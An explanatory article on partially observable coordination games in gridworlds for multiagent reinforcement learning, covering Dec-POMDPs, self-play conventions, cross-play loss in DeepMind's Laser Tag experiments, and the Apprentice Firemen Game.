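# Partially observable coordination games in gridworlds as a testbed for multiagent learning

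## Coordination games on grids that agents only partly see

A gridworld is a simulated world of square cells in which one or more agents, the programs that choose the moves, act in discrete steps. At each step, an agent can typically move one cell, stay where it is, or do something to a neighbouring cell, such as pushing a box. A coordination game in a gridworld gives two or more agents a task whose result depends on how well their actions fit together. The game is partially observable when each agent receives only part of the information about the current state. Often, an agent sees only the cells within a certain distance, called its view radius.

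Researchers in multiagent reinforcement learning, the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in the same world, use such games to test what the agents have learned. Two agents that trained together can look very competent as a pair, but experiments on small grids since 2017 have shown that they often fail with a partner they have never met. Some of these experiments also suggest that the failures get worse as the agents see less of the map. This is hard to establish because a bigger map, an unfamiliar situation or an agent that never learned the task properly can produce the same drop in score.

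### The model behind the games

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed. Agents receive rewards during an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish, and the return is the sum of those rewards. Later rewards are often discounted by multiplying a reward that arrives after t steps by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. An agent learns by searching for a policy with a high expected return.

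The standard model for a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In Amato's (2026) version, from *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, several agents act in a world whose true state none of them observes directly. At every step they all act at once, each on its own information. The world then changes, the team receives one reward, and each agent receives its own observation.

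The model is a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, r, {Ωᵢ}, Z, H, γ⟩. "Meeting on a Grid", one of the test problems in Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, is a small example. Two robots on a two-by-two grid try to spend as much time as possible on the same square.

- I is the set of agents, here the two robots.
- S is the set of states, together with a distribution b₀ over starting states. Each robot can stand on any of four squares, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 states. The robots start diagonally across from each other.
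- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i: up, down, left, right, stay. A joint action a contains one action for each agent.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a turns state s into state s′. A robot that heads for an open square gets there with probability 0.6; otherwise it goes astray or stays put.
- r(s, a) is the reward to the whole team: 1 when the robots share a square and 0 when they do not.
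- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i can receive, and Z(o | a, s′) is the probability of the joint observation o after a has led to s′. A robot senses only whether it has a wall to its left or right. It cannot sense the other robot at all.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps, and γ is the discount factor. Meeting on a Grid has no last step and uses γ = 0.9.

Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after the history hᵢ of the agent's own past actions and observations. The history matters because earlier observations may contain information missing from the current one. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent on a foraging grid whose best move is towards an item just outside its field of view. If the agent saw the item a few steps earlier, it can remember where to go. Amato notes that policies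 that react only to the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse than policies with memory. A joint policy π consists of one policy per agent, and a solution of the game is a joint policy with the highest expected return J(π).

In a partially observable stochastic game, each agent i has its own reward function rᵢ. The Dec-POMDP is the special case in which all the rᵢ equal a single function r. Agents with a common reward never have a reason to work against each other, so a poor result must come from missing information, incompatible choices or poor learning. When rewards are separate, it may also come from a conflict of interest. Laser Tag, the 2017 game that started this line of experiments, has separate rewards.

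The problem is hard even on a grid of four squares. With five actions and four possible observations, a robot can have 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 observation histories over three steps. A deterministic policy picks one action for each history, so there are 5²¹ such policies, about 4.8 × 10¹⁴, and roughly 2.3 × 10²⁹ pairs of policies for the two robots. Good algorithms do not enumerate them all, but solving a Dec-POMDP optimally over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that computation time can grow doubly exponentially in the worst case. The same problem for one agent that sees the whole state takes polynomial time.

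Planning researchers, who take T, Z and r as given, were working on grid problems like this in the 2000s. Another problem in the set that Bernstein and colleagues used is a box-pushing task from 2007, on a four-by-three grid with two small boxes and a large one. Either robot can move a small box to the goal row for a reward of 10. The large box is worth 100 and moves only if both robots push at the same time. In all of these problems, one planner computes both policies and gives each robot its own. The planner may also include a "correlation device", a common source of random signals that lets the robots coordinate their random choices without exchanging observations. A robot may therefore not know where its partner is, but the partner's plan always fits its own, and it never has to work with an unfamiliar partner. The team's only handicap is that its information is split between the robots.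 On Meeting on a Grid, a single controller with access to both robots' observations would reach a value of 7.129, while two robots that cannot pool their observations may achieve much less.

### Learning together

Learning does away with the planner. The simplest method is independent learning, in which every agent runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats its partner as part of the environment. In the version based on Q-learning, agent i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of the return it can expect from action aᵢ after history hᵢ. After each step it corrects that estimate:

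Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here α is a learning rate, hᵢ′ is the history after the step, and the maximum is over the agent's next actions a′. The term in brackets is the difference between the value estimated after the step and the agent's previous estimate. The partner's action does not appear in the formula, although it affects both the reward and the next observation. The estimate therefore averages over the partner's actions during training, and it shifts as the partner learns.

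Agents that learn together learn in self-play. According to Albrecht and colleagues, this term can mean either that all agents use the same learning algorithm or that one policy trains directly against itself. In both cases, the objective is to find the pair of policies that maximises J(π₁, π₂), as Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) write in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. This objective does not reward π₁ for working with any partner other than π₂.

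Suppose two agents, neither of which can see or signal to the other, each go through a left or a right door. They each receive a reward of 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. If agent 2 goes left with probability p, agent 1's expected reward is p for going left and 1 − p for going right. When chance pushes p slightly above one half, left has the higher expected reward, so agent 1 starts going left more often, which makes left the better choice for agent 2 as well. Each agent's shift reinforces the other's until both always go left. If the first random moves had favored the right door, both would always go right, and they would still earn the full reward. The shared choice of door is a convention, meaning an arbitrary choice that is useful only if both agents make it.

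Agents can also fail to settle on one door during training. If each agent's estimates for the two doors are equal, both tables are correct, because the doors are equally good, but neither agent can tell from its own table which door the other will take. Amato uses this to show that even optimal Q-values do not guarantee optimal play.

Uncertainty about a partner can also lead an agent to avoid the better option. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014) work through an example by Craig Boutilier in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, which first appeared in 2000. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 5 to the team and a risky branch on which both agents must then pick one of two actions, for +10 if they match and −10 if they do not. If the second agent picks its first action with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, betting on its likelier action succeeds at most three times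 in four and earns at most 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 on average. The first agent therefore gains nothing by leaving the safe branch, and while it stays there, the second agent has no incentive to settle on one action. The team is stuck earning 5 when it could earn 10.

### Pairing agents from different training runs

Conventions go unnoticed when agents play only with the partners they trained with. To expose them, researchers train a team several times, changing only the random seed, and then mix agents from different training runs. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, arranged the results in a square matrix, first for Laser Tag, under the name joint-policy correlation. The entry in row i and column j is the mean return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j, so only the diagonal entries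 are for agents that trained together. Later authors call this a cross-play matrix.

Let D be the mean of the diagonal entries, the self-play score, and O the mean of all the others, the cross-play score. The cross-play gap is D − O, in the units of the game. The proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D,

the share of its self-play score that a team can expect to lose when its members come from different runs.

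Suppose that four training runs of the two-door game end with two teams that go left and two that go right.

| First agent from | Second agent from run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (right) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Run 4 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four diagonal entries are 1, so D = 1. Of the twelve other entries, four are 1 and eight are 0, so O = 1/3 and R = 2/3. The figure is this high partly because there are so few runs: each team finds only one like-minded team among the other three. With ten runs and an even split, R is 5/9, and as the number of runs grows it tends to 1/2. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) has the same number in a traffic version, where robots that learned in separate runs to swerve either left or right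 crash half the time. (Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with a new partner at the first attempt.)

The loss is larger when there are more conventions to choose from. Hu and colleagues use a game with ten identical levers, in which two players score a point only if both pull the same one. Teams in self-play score 1.0, while two players who cannot agree beforehand score 0.1 on average, a loss of nine tenths. In general, if a run settles on convention c with probability p(c) and a mismatch earns nothing, R tends to 1 minus the sum of the squares of the p(c). If nine runs in ten settle on the left door, R is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for an even split, though the rules are the same. R therefore depends on how widely the runs scatter across conventions as well as on how much reward a mismatch loses.

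R is also noisy when there are few runs. If each run of the two-door game is equally likely to settle on either door, four runs all settle on the same door with probability 1/8. The matrix is then all ones and R = 0, even though the game is purely a matter of convention. With ten runs, the probability falls to 1/512.

Lanctot and colleagues state the ratio for games with non-negative rewards, and Boutilier's example shows why the restriction is needed. If four runs have all learned to use the risky branch, two with each matching action, then D = 10, the other entries average (4 × 10 − 8 × 10) / 12 = −10/3, and R is 4/3, a loss of 133%. Adding 10 points to every outcome doesn't change the agents' problem, but it lowers R to 2/3. The gap D − O is 40/3 in both cases. A ratio is informative only where a return of zero has a real meaning, such as "nothing achieved", and it becomes unstable when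 D is close to zero.

With more than two players, each player i has its own table. For n players and d runs, the table has dⁿ entries, of which d belong to intact teams, whose players all come from the same run. Dᵢ is the mean of those d entries, Oᵢ is the mean of the remaining dⁿ − d, and player i's loss is Rᵢ = (Dᵢ − Oᵢ) / Dᵢ. Each player has a separate loss because some may suffer more than others in a game with unequal roles. Four players and five runs give 625 entries, 620 of them off the diagonal. In 80 of those 620, three players from the same run play with one from another run, and in only 120 do all four come from different runs. For large teams, Lanctot and colleagues suggest estimating Oᵢ from a sample.

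### Why the grids are small

Tests that need many complete training runs are more practical in games where training takes little compute. Albrecht and colleagues compare two learning methods on an 11-by-11 foraging grid and average over 50 independent training runs, which would take a lot of compute in a large video game. Testing agents in pairs adds to the compute needed. In *OvercookedV2*, a study of a cooking game on small grids, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) matched ten agents with one another for 500 episodes per pairing, so a single matrix took 50,000 episodes.

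Agents' behavior is also easy to follow on small grids. In the foraging game, two agents start in the top corners. One item needs only one agent to lift it, and the other needs both. The best joint policy is simple and takes 13 steps. The agent on the right walks straight to the heavy item and waits, while the agent on the left collects the light item and then joins it. When a pairing fails, an observer can see which agent waited in the wrong place. The card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own, has long been the main test for coordination with new partners. Gessler and colleagues object that its complexity makes the agents' behavior hard to understand and that training takes a lot of computation. Hanabi is also a single fixed game, whereas their kitchens have a layout editor and an adjustable view.

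Changing the view radius tests the effect of hidden information most directly. In the formal model, it alters the observation function Z but leaves the states, dynamics and rewards unchanged, whereas changing the map alters nearly everything. With a square view of radius v, an agent sees (2v + 1)² cells, so radius 1 covers 9 of the 121 cells of an 11-by-11 grid, and an agent in the corner needs radius 10 to see the whole map. Doubling the side of the grid at the same radius hides a larger share of it, but also lengthens every route and multiplies the situations an agent can meet. If scores between unfamiliar partners then fall, these other changes could be causes too.

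Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) note in *SMACv2* that agents on grids typically handle far fewer input variables than agents in their benchmark, which builds on the video game StarCraft II. Results from agents with a nine-cell view may therefore not carry over to richer worlds.

### When hidden information matters

Taking information away from agents does not necessarily make their task harder. If a game always begins in the same state and its dynamics are deterministic, a team can record every action from one run of its best joint policy. Each agent can then repeat its own list of actions without observing anything, and the team will earn the same return. An optimal policy therefore exists that uses only the time step and the agent's identity, so what the agents can see does not affect the best possible return.

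Ellis and colleagues applied this argument to the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 battle scenarios in which a separate agent controls each unit. The game is described as partially observable, and researchers had used it for years to compare methods for such problems. Ellis and colleagues trained "blind" agents that received only the time step and their own identity, and compared them with agents that had the usual observations. In several scenarios the blind agents won as often as the agents with observations, and in others they won less often but still respectably. There were only four maps on which no blind agent learned a good policy.

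Randomness in the starting positions or the dynamics is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful when one agent observes something that is relevant to another agent's present or future choice, and the other agent neither knows it nor can infer it from its own observation. A kitchen order that only one cook can read meets this definition. If the soup in the order always matches the colour of a lamp that both cooks can see, hiding the order changes nothing, because the second cook can infer the soup from the lamp. A fact that no agent can ever discover does not count either. It may lower the best possible return, but coordination cannot recover the loss.

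Both of these arguments concern teams whose members know what to expect of each other. A partner from another training run adds uncertainty even when the environment is deterministic. The two-door game has a fixed start and deterministic dynamics, and "both go left" is a fixed sequence that earns the full return. If the first agent chooses before the second and the second watches, the return doesn't improve for agents trained together, but agents from different runs can use the observation to coordinate. If the second agent has learned to follow the first, every entry of the matrix is 1, so D = O = 1 and R = 0.

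A second agent that can see its partner's choice may still not learn to follow it. During training, the first agent comes to choose the same door every time, say the left one. From then on, a second agent that follows its partner gets exactly the same return as one that always goes left, so the return does not favor either policy. If training ends with "always left" in two runs and "always right" in the other two, the matrix is the one in the table above and R is still 2/3. A wider view can lower the loss only if something in training, such as a partner whose choices vary, gives the second agent a higher return for using it.

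Gessler and colleagues produced this failure in the Button Game. One agent, Alice, sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and presses any one of N buttons. Each press lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button Alice presses, the bulb's number is odd for one pet and even for the other, so the agents need no convention. The other agent, Bob, sees the bulb and guesses the pet, for +10 or −10 points. The researchers trained ten pairs with independent Q-learning. The agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with partners from other pairs, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs its own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten Alices. The other Bobs lacked state coverage, which is experience in training of the situations they would meet at test time. The same lack accounts for most of the cross-play gap in the original,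 fully visible Overcooked kitchens.

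## Laser Tag: losses between separately trained agents on three maps

The matrix of pairings between training runs comes from a paper by Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind, which is mainly about a new training method. They argued that under the usual method, independent learning, agents overfit to each other, meaning that each learns a policy that suits the one partner it has met and few others. Researchers had already studied such problems in cooperative games where every agent sees the whole state, and the DeepMind group looked for them in gridworlds where agents have a limited view. They named the effect joint-policy correlation, meaning that policies did well together when they had developed together.

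### Three games with the same view

In all three of the paper's grid games, an agent sees 17 cells ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. Including the agent's own row and column, this is a window of 21 by 20 cells that turns with the agent. The agent receives it as a colour image with one pixel per cell. Each agent has ten actions. It can turn left or right, step in any of four directions, stand still or fire a light beam straight ahead, and two further actions combine a forward step with a turn. Both agents choose their actions at the same time, and the simulator carries them out in random order. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps.

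The agents start each episode at random spawn points marked on the map. In Laser Tag, an agent earns 1 point for hitting the other twice with its beam, and the target moves to a spawn point but loses no points. Gathering has no tagging. The agents collect apples for 1 point each, and the apples grow back at a fixed rate. In Pathfind, each agent has its own destination. When both have arrived, each earns 1 point and the episode ends.

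Each agent had its own neural network and learned independently with an algorithm called Reactor. The network contained an LSTM, a layer that gives the agent memory by carrying an internal state from one step to the next. Training used sequences of 32 steps, which limits how far back the algorithm can directly connect a reward with something the agent saw. The researchers noticed similar effects when they replaced Reactor with DQN, a deep-learning version of Q-learning, so the losses are not specific to Reactor.

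Each pairing in the matrix played 100 episodes, and its entry is the average of the two players' rewards added together.

### Losses for independent learners

| Game and map | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play gap | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 10.41 | 0.342 |
| Laser Tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 14.00 | 0.625 in print; 0.607 from the means |
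| Laser Tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 14.44 | 0.717 |
| Gathering, field | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| Pathfind, merge | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.41 | 0.022 |

On small2, a seven-by-seven map, two agents from different runs scored about a third less than two agents that had trained together. All the agents had learned by the same method on the same map and could see most of it at any time. On small4, the largest Laser Tag map, the loss was more than 70%.

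The small3 row contains an error. Its two means give a loss of 14.00 / 23.06 = 0.607, but Lanctot and colleagues print 0.625 in both the conference proceedings and their longer technical report. In the same row, the means for the new training method give a loss of 0.131, but the printed loss is 0.082. It is unclear whether the means or the ratios are wrong. Whether its loss is 0.607 or 0.625, small3 falls between the other two maps.

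The averages conceal large differences between pairings. The paper includes the full matrices for small2 and small4, with five training runs each. This is the one for small2:

| First player from | Second player from run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 0 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Run 1 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
| Run 2 | 14.6 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 7.3 | 23.8 |
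| Run 3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| Run 4 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | 29.8 |

The diagonal entries, for agents trained together, range only from 29.8 to 30.8, so every run produced a team that scored well. The other entries, for agents trained separately, range from 3.7 to 31.7, and two of them are higher than any diagonal entry. The 34% loss is thus an average over pairings whose losses range from none to almost total.

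Much of the loss on small2 comes from a single agent. The second player from run 3 scored 30.6 with its own partner but between 3.7 and 11.0 with partners from the other four runs. These four pairings make up a fifth of the cross-play entries but 45% of the total shortfall. Without them, the loss would be 23%. The first player from run 3 scored well with every partner. The rules treat both players alike, but the two have separate networks and evidently learned different things.

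Some pairs of runs fail only when a particular run supplies the first player. The first player from run 3 and the second from run 0 scored 27.3, while the first from run 0 and the second from run 3 scored 3.7. In the two-door game, the order makes no difference, because two runs either share a convention or they don't. A division of roles could explain the pattern in Laser Tag. If one agent in a team searches while the other mostly waits, a searcher can work with many partners, but two waiting agents will rarely meet. The scores fit this explanation only roughly, and they don't show how the agents moved.

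On small4, failure is the normal outcome:

| First player from | Second player from run 0 | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 0 | 23.0 | 2.9 | 18.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Run 1 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Run 2 | 18.2 | 2.3 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Run 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 20.5 | 4.7 |
| Run 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 19.2 |

Sixteen of the 20 cross-play entries are below 9. In four pairings, the two agents together averaged less than one tag per 1,000-step episode. Agents from runs 0 and 2, however, scored 18.5 and 18.2 with each other, nearly as much as with their own partners. These runs look like two teams in the two-door game that happened to pick the same door. Excluding either run raises the measured loss, to 0.78 without run 0 and 0.79 without run 2.

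### A limited view without a loss

Agents in Gathering and Pathfind have the same 21-by-20 window as agents in Laser Tag, yet they lose almost no reward with unfamiliar partners. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that these games do not require coordination and that the agents' policies are independent.

If an agent in Gathering collects the same number of apples on average whoever else is on the map, pairing agents from different runs causes no loss. Let aᵢ be the mean return of the first player from run i, and bⱼ that of the second player from run j. The entry for the pair is then aᵢ + bⱼ. With d runs, each aᵢ and each bⱼ appears once on the diagonal and d − 1 times elsewhere. D and O therefore both equal the mean of the aᵢ plus the mean of the bⱼ, and R = 0.

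This holds even if the runs differ greatly in skill or the agents can see very little. A narrow view may make apples harder to find, which lowers aᵢ and bⱼ, but it lowers the self-play and cross-play scores by the same amount. Hidden information can produce a cross-play gap only when the value of an agent's policy depends on what its partner does.

In Laser Tag, the second player from run 3 scores 30.6 with its own partner. A weak player would score low there too, so by the same calculation, the losses must come from how this player's policy combines with the others.

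Gathering is a particularly good counterexample because its agents see less of their map than any of the Laser Tag agents do. The field has 882 cells (42 wide by 21 high), and the window could cover fewer than half of them even if it lay entirely inside the map. Averaged over all positions and directions, an agent sees about 28% of the field, compared with 57% on small4. If a restricted view were enough to cause a large cross-play gap, Gathering should be the most likely place to find one.

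Pathfind is closer to a real coordination problem, since it is the only one of the three games with a common reward, and each agent's reward depends on the other's arrival. On the map tested, the two routes also merge several times into a passage one cell wide, where the agents can block each other. The loss is still only 2.2%. An agent that has learned to walk to its own destination works well with any partner that does the same, and losing a few steps in a narrow passage matters little.

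The Pathfind scores, however, do not match the published rules. Under those rules, both agents earn 1 point and the episode then ends, so the total cannot exceed 2, but the scores are around 109. The rewards in the experiment must have differed from the description. If they differed only by a constant factor, the proportional loss R is unaffected.

### Map size and visibility

In their introduction, Lanctot and colleagues write that "the severity increases as the environment becomes more partially-observed". When reporting the results, they more accurately mention two changes, a larger map and a more restricted view of it. The window was the same size on all three Laser Tag maps, so the agents saw a smaller share of the larger maps only because those maps were larger.

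| | small2 | small3 | small4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width × height in cells | 7 × 7 | 14 × 7 | 20 × 12 |
| Cells with walls | 8 | 13 | 18 |
| Spawn points | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Average share of the map in view | 80% | 71% | 57% |
| Possible placements of the two agents | 26,240 | 114,240 | 784,992 |

The shares in view are averages over every cell and all four directions, calculated from the dimensions of the maps and the window. They don't account for any cells that walls might hide. The placements are the ways to put two agents on different open cells, each facing one of four directions.

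From small2 to small4, the share of the map outside an agent's view roughly doubles, from 20% to 43%. The number of possible placements grows 30-fold, so an agent on small4 is much more likely to meet its new partner in a situation that never came up in training. Walking between opposite corners takes at least 30 steps instead of 12, so agents that fail to meet waste more time. That walk is also nearly as long as the 32-step sequences used in training, which could make it harder to learn where a partner is likely to be. After a tag, the target can reappear in any of seven places instead of four. Every change except the first could increase the loss even if both agents saw the whole map.

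The sizes of the changes between maps are not clear evidence for an effect of visibility either. From small2 to small3, the average view shrinks by 9 percentage points and the cross-play gap grows from 10.41 to 14.00. From small3 to small4, the view shrinks by another 14 points, but the gap barely changes, from 14.00 to 14.44. Differences in walls also confound the second comparison less, because small4 has exactly the same walls as small3 in its upper left corner and adds mostly empty space. The layout of small2 is quite different from both.

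The proportional loss rises from 0.607 on small3 to 0.717 on small4, mostly because the self-play score is lower. If the teams on small4 had scored 23.06 in self-play, as on small3, the gap of 14.44 would have meant a loss of 0.626. The larger gap therefore accounts for about 0.02 of the rise, and the lower self-play score accounts for the remaining 0.09.

There is still a case for the ratio if tags are rarer on larger maps because the agents have farther to walk. A gap of 14 tags is then more serious when a good team makes 20 than when it makes 23. Separately trained agents score 66% of the self-play score on small2, 39% on small3 and 28% on small4. But self-play scores may also be lower on larger maps because the agents have not learned them as well. Nobody has established how many tags a perfect team could make on each map, so it is unclear how much of the fall in self-play score from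 30 to 20 comes from distance and how much from weak training.

With only five runs, chance could also affect the results. Leaving out any one run gives losses between 0.29 and 0.39 on small2, and between 0.63 and 0.79 on small4. These ranges are far apart, so the difference between the smallest and largest maps does not depend on any single run. The difference between small3 and small4 is less certain, because the small3 loss is only just below the small4 range and the paper does not include the matrix that would show how much it varies.

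Agents can also easily inspect the cells outside their view. On small2, these cells are always behind the agent, so it can see them by turning around. An agent that looks both ways along the map sees all of small3 and nearly all of small4. Walls may hide some cells, and the partner can move in the meantime, but an agent with a memory can soon find out where its partner is. The 34% loss on small2 is therefore more striking, since not knowing the partner's position is unlikely to be the main cause. The three maps therefore cover only mild partial observability, much milder than in some later grid games where agents see only nine cells.

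The experiment therefore supports the claim that, in Laser Tag, independent learners lose more with unfamiliar partners on larger maps, which is weaker than the claim in the paper's introduction. Later experiments keep the map fixed and change only the agents' view to address how much of this increase is due to hidden information.

### What the scores measure

A tagged player loses no points, so the sum of both players' rewards is the number of tags in the episode. A team that scores 30 on small2 makes about one tag every 33 steps. The total is the same whether each agent tags the other 15 times or one agent makes all 30 tags.

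One agent can gain even when the total falls. Suppose that two agents usually score 15 each, and that one of them then plays an agent it did not train with, tags it 20 times and is never tagged. The total drops from 30 to 20, a loss of a third, although the first agent scored more than it usually does with its own partner. Lanctot and colleagues write that an independently learned policy "could expect to lose 34.2% of its reward" on small2. That is correct as an average over all the players, but some of them may have gained. Separate tables for the two players would show whether any did, but the Laser Tag results are available only as sums.

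Very low totals are ambiguous too. Two agents that score 0.5 in an episode may be waiting for each other in different corners, or they may be skilled at staying out of each other's line of fire. The second explanation is less likely because an agent has little to gain from avoiding tags: it loses no points when hit, although it may end up far from a good position. The researchers published videos of DQN-trained pairs on small2 and small3, and labelled the videos of agents from different runs as examples of miscoordination.

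Sources differ on whether Laser Tag is a coordination game. The paper by Lanctot and colleagues describes its setting as a mixture of cooperation and competition, and calls the grids "coordination games". One of its three conference reviewers objected that the experiments included no collaborative games, and described them as two-player competitive games. Another, who liked the paper, wrote that independent learners generalise poorly to new "opponent behaviours". The OpenSpiel software library still includes Laser Tag, and its catalogue, *Available games*, also describes agents that attempt to tag each other. Pathfind does have a common reward, at least in the final version of the paper, but it is one of the two games without a notable loss.

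The reviewer's objection does not undermine the main finding. Each agent was trained to make as many tags as possible, and on average it made far fewer with a partner from another run. Its policy had become fitted to its training partner, whether that partner is called a teammate or an opponent. However, the Laser Tag results cannot show that the agents failed at a task they were trying to accomplish together, because a policy overfitted to one opponent would produce the same kind of matrix.

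*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports a similar weakness in learning agents that share a goal. In *Tag*, one of its environments, two chasers must work together to catch a runner. The researchers trained the runners first and then kept the runner's policy fixed while the chasers learned, so the two learning agents had no reason to compete. Chasers trained with independent PPO, a widely used form of independent learning, did well with their own partners but much worse with chasers from other training runs. The problem that Lanctot and colleagues found in 2017 is therefore not limited to games with separate rewards or to the learning algorithms of that time.

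The chasers' losses had other causes besides conventions that only their own partners shared. The chasers had also adapted to one particular runner, and did much worse against a runner they had not met in training. Many of the policies involved free-riding, in which one chaser leaves most of the work to the other. If two free-riders from different teams are paired, each may leave the chase to the other, and the runner escapes even though the two have no conflicting convention about how to catch it.

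## The Apprentice Firemen Game: choosing in view of a partner or alone

In Laser Tag, every team scored well with its own members, and losses appeared only when agents from different training runs met. Hidden information can also steer a team towards a poor outcome while it is still learning. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Tuyls and Savani, 2018) introduces a gridworld for studying this, the Apprentice Firemen Game. Two agents each choose a piece of equipment and then fight a fire together. They can watch each other choose in one layout but not in the other. The final version of the paper dates from 2019, and Palmer's doctoral thesis, *Independent Learning Approaches* (2020), describes the same experiments in more detail.

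### A good choice with a bad average

The fire game extends the Climb Game, a payoff table that Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced in 1998. Two players each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the number in the table for that pair of choices.

| Player 1 chooses | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C | Player 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
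| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best outcome is (A, A), but early in training a partner's choices are close to random. The last column shows what each choice earns on average against such a partner. A averages (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33, the worst of the three. Player 2's averages, taken down the columns, are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67, so C looks best to both players. As each player chooses C more often, A becomes even less attractive to the other.

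Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. A choice that does tolerably well whatever the partner does gets a higher estimated value than one that is excellent with one response and terrible with another. In the two-door game, by contrast, both conventions are equally good and the team only has to settle on one.

The players might not stay at (C, C). Once player 2 has settled on C, player 1 earns 6 instead of 5 by switching to B, and player 2 can then raise the payoff to 7 by switching to B as well. They are then stuck at (B, B), because a player who moves to A alone gets −30. In a thesis on the subject, Dam (2022) defines relative overgeneralisation as a preference for a suboptimal equilibrium over the optimal one. An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. The suboptimal equilibrium here is (B, B) rather than (C,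 C), since player 1 can improve on (C, C) by switching to B alone.

### The game on a grid

Each episode starts with a fire at a random place in the main area. The agents first walk to a pickup area, where an agent takes an explosive device (A), a fire extinguisher (B) or a fire blanket (C) by stepping onto the item's cell. The agent then turns the colour of its equipment and cannot switch to another item. The episode ends when both agents stand next to the fire, and they receive a reward only then.

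In the deterministic version, the agents earn 0.8 if both bring explosives, 0.6 if both bring extinguishers and 0.4 if both bring blankets. They earn −1 if one brings an explosive and the other an extinguisher. If agent 1 brings an extinguisher and agent 2 a blanket, they earn 0.5, and the remaining combinations earn 0. Against a random partner, agent 1 averages −0.07 with an explosive (A), 0.03 with an extinguisher (B) and 0.13 with a blanket (C). The actions rank in the same order as in the Climb Game, but the incentive to avoid A is weaker. C's lead over A is a quarter of the best payoff, compared with almost three quarters in the Climb Game.

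Two other versions add noise to the rewards. With partially stochastic rewards, two extinguishers earn 1 in 60% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The average is still 0.6, but the reward of 1 is higher than the reward for two explosives. With fully stochastic rewards, every combination has two possible rewards. This version also reduces the penalty for the worst mistake, combining an explosive with an extinguisher, which earns either 0.2 or −1. The average is −0.4 if both are equally likely.

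Layout 1 is a 16-by-15 grid. The agents start in opposite corners of one compartment and share a pickup area, so each can see what the other takes. In layout 2, they start in separate chambers of a larger grid and each sees only a 13-by-13 window around itself, so neither can see the other's choice until it is too late to respond.

"Always take the explosive" is part of a best joint policy in both layouts, and an agent can follow it without knowing anything about its partner. Seclusion therefore does not lower the highest return a team can achieve. If teams do worse in layout 2, it is because the best policy is harder to learn there.

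Some trained agents that held incompatible equipment put off the penalty by staying away from the fire, which kept the episode from ending. The researchers then added a limit of 10,000 steps, with a reward of −1 for reaching it. The limit keeps episodes finite but does little to remove the incentive to stall, because with the game's discount factor of 0.95, a penalty 200 steps away counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its size.

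### Three ways to treat a bad result

All the agents were independent learners using deep Q-networks with no memory of earlier observations. They differed in what they did when a result was worse than expected, that is, when δ (the bracketed difference in the Q-learning update) was negative.

Hysteretic Q-learning uses two learning rates, with β smaller than α:

Q ← Q + αδ if δ > 0, and Q ← Q + βδ otherwise.

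The agent gives bad results less weight because they may come from the partner's exploration. If β is a tenth of α and player 1 in the Climb Game faces a partner that chooses at random, player 1's estimates settle around 6.67 for A, 4.76 for B and 4.17 for C, so A ranks first.

The same optimism leads the agent to overvalue actions whose rewards vary by chance. In a noisy version of the Climb Game, (B, B) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 7. When β is a tenth of α, two players who keep choosing B come to value it at 12.7, more than the 11 they would get from (A, A).

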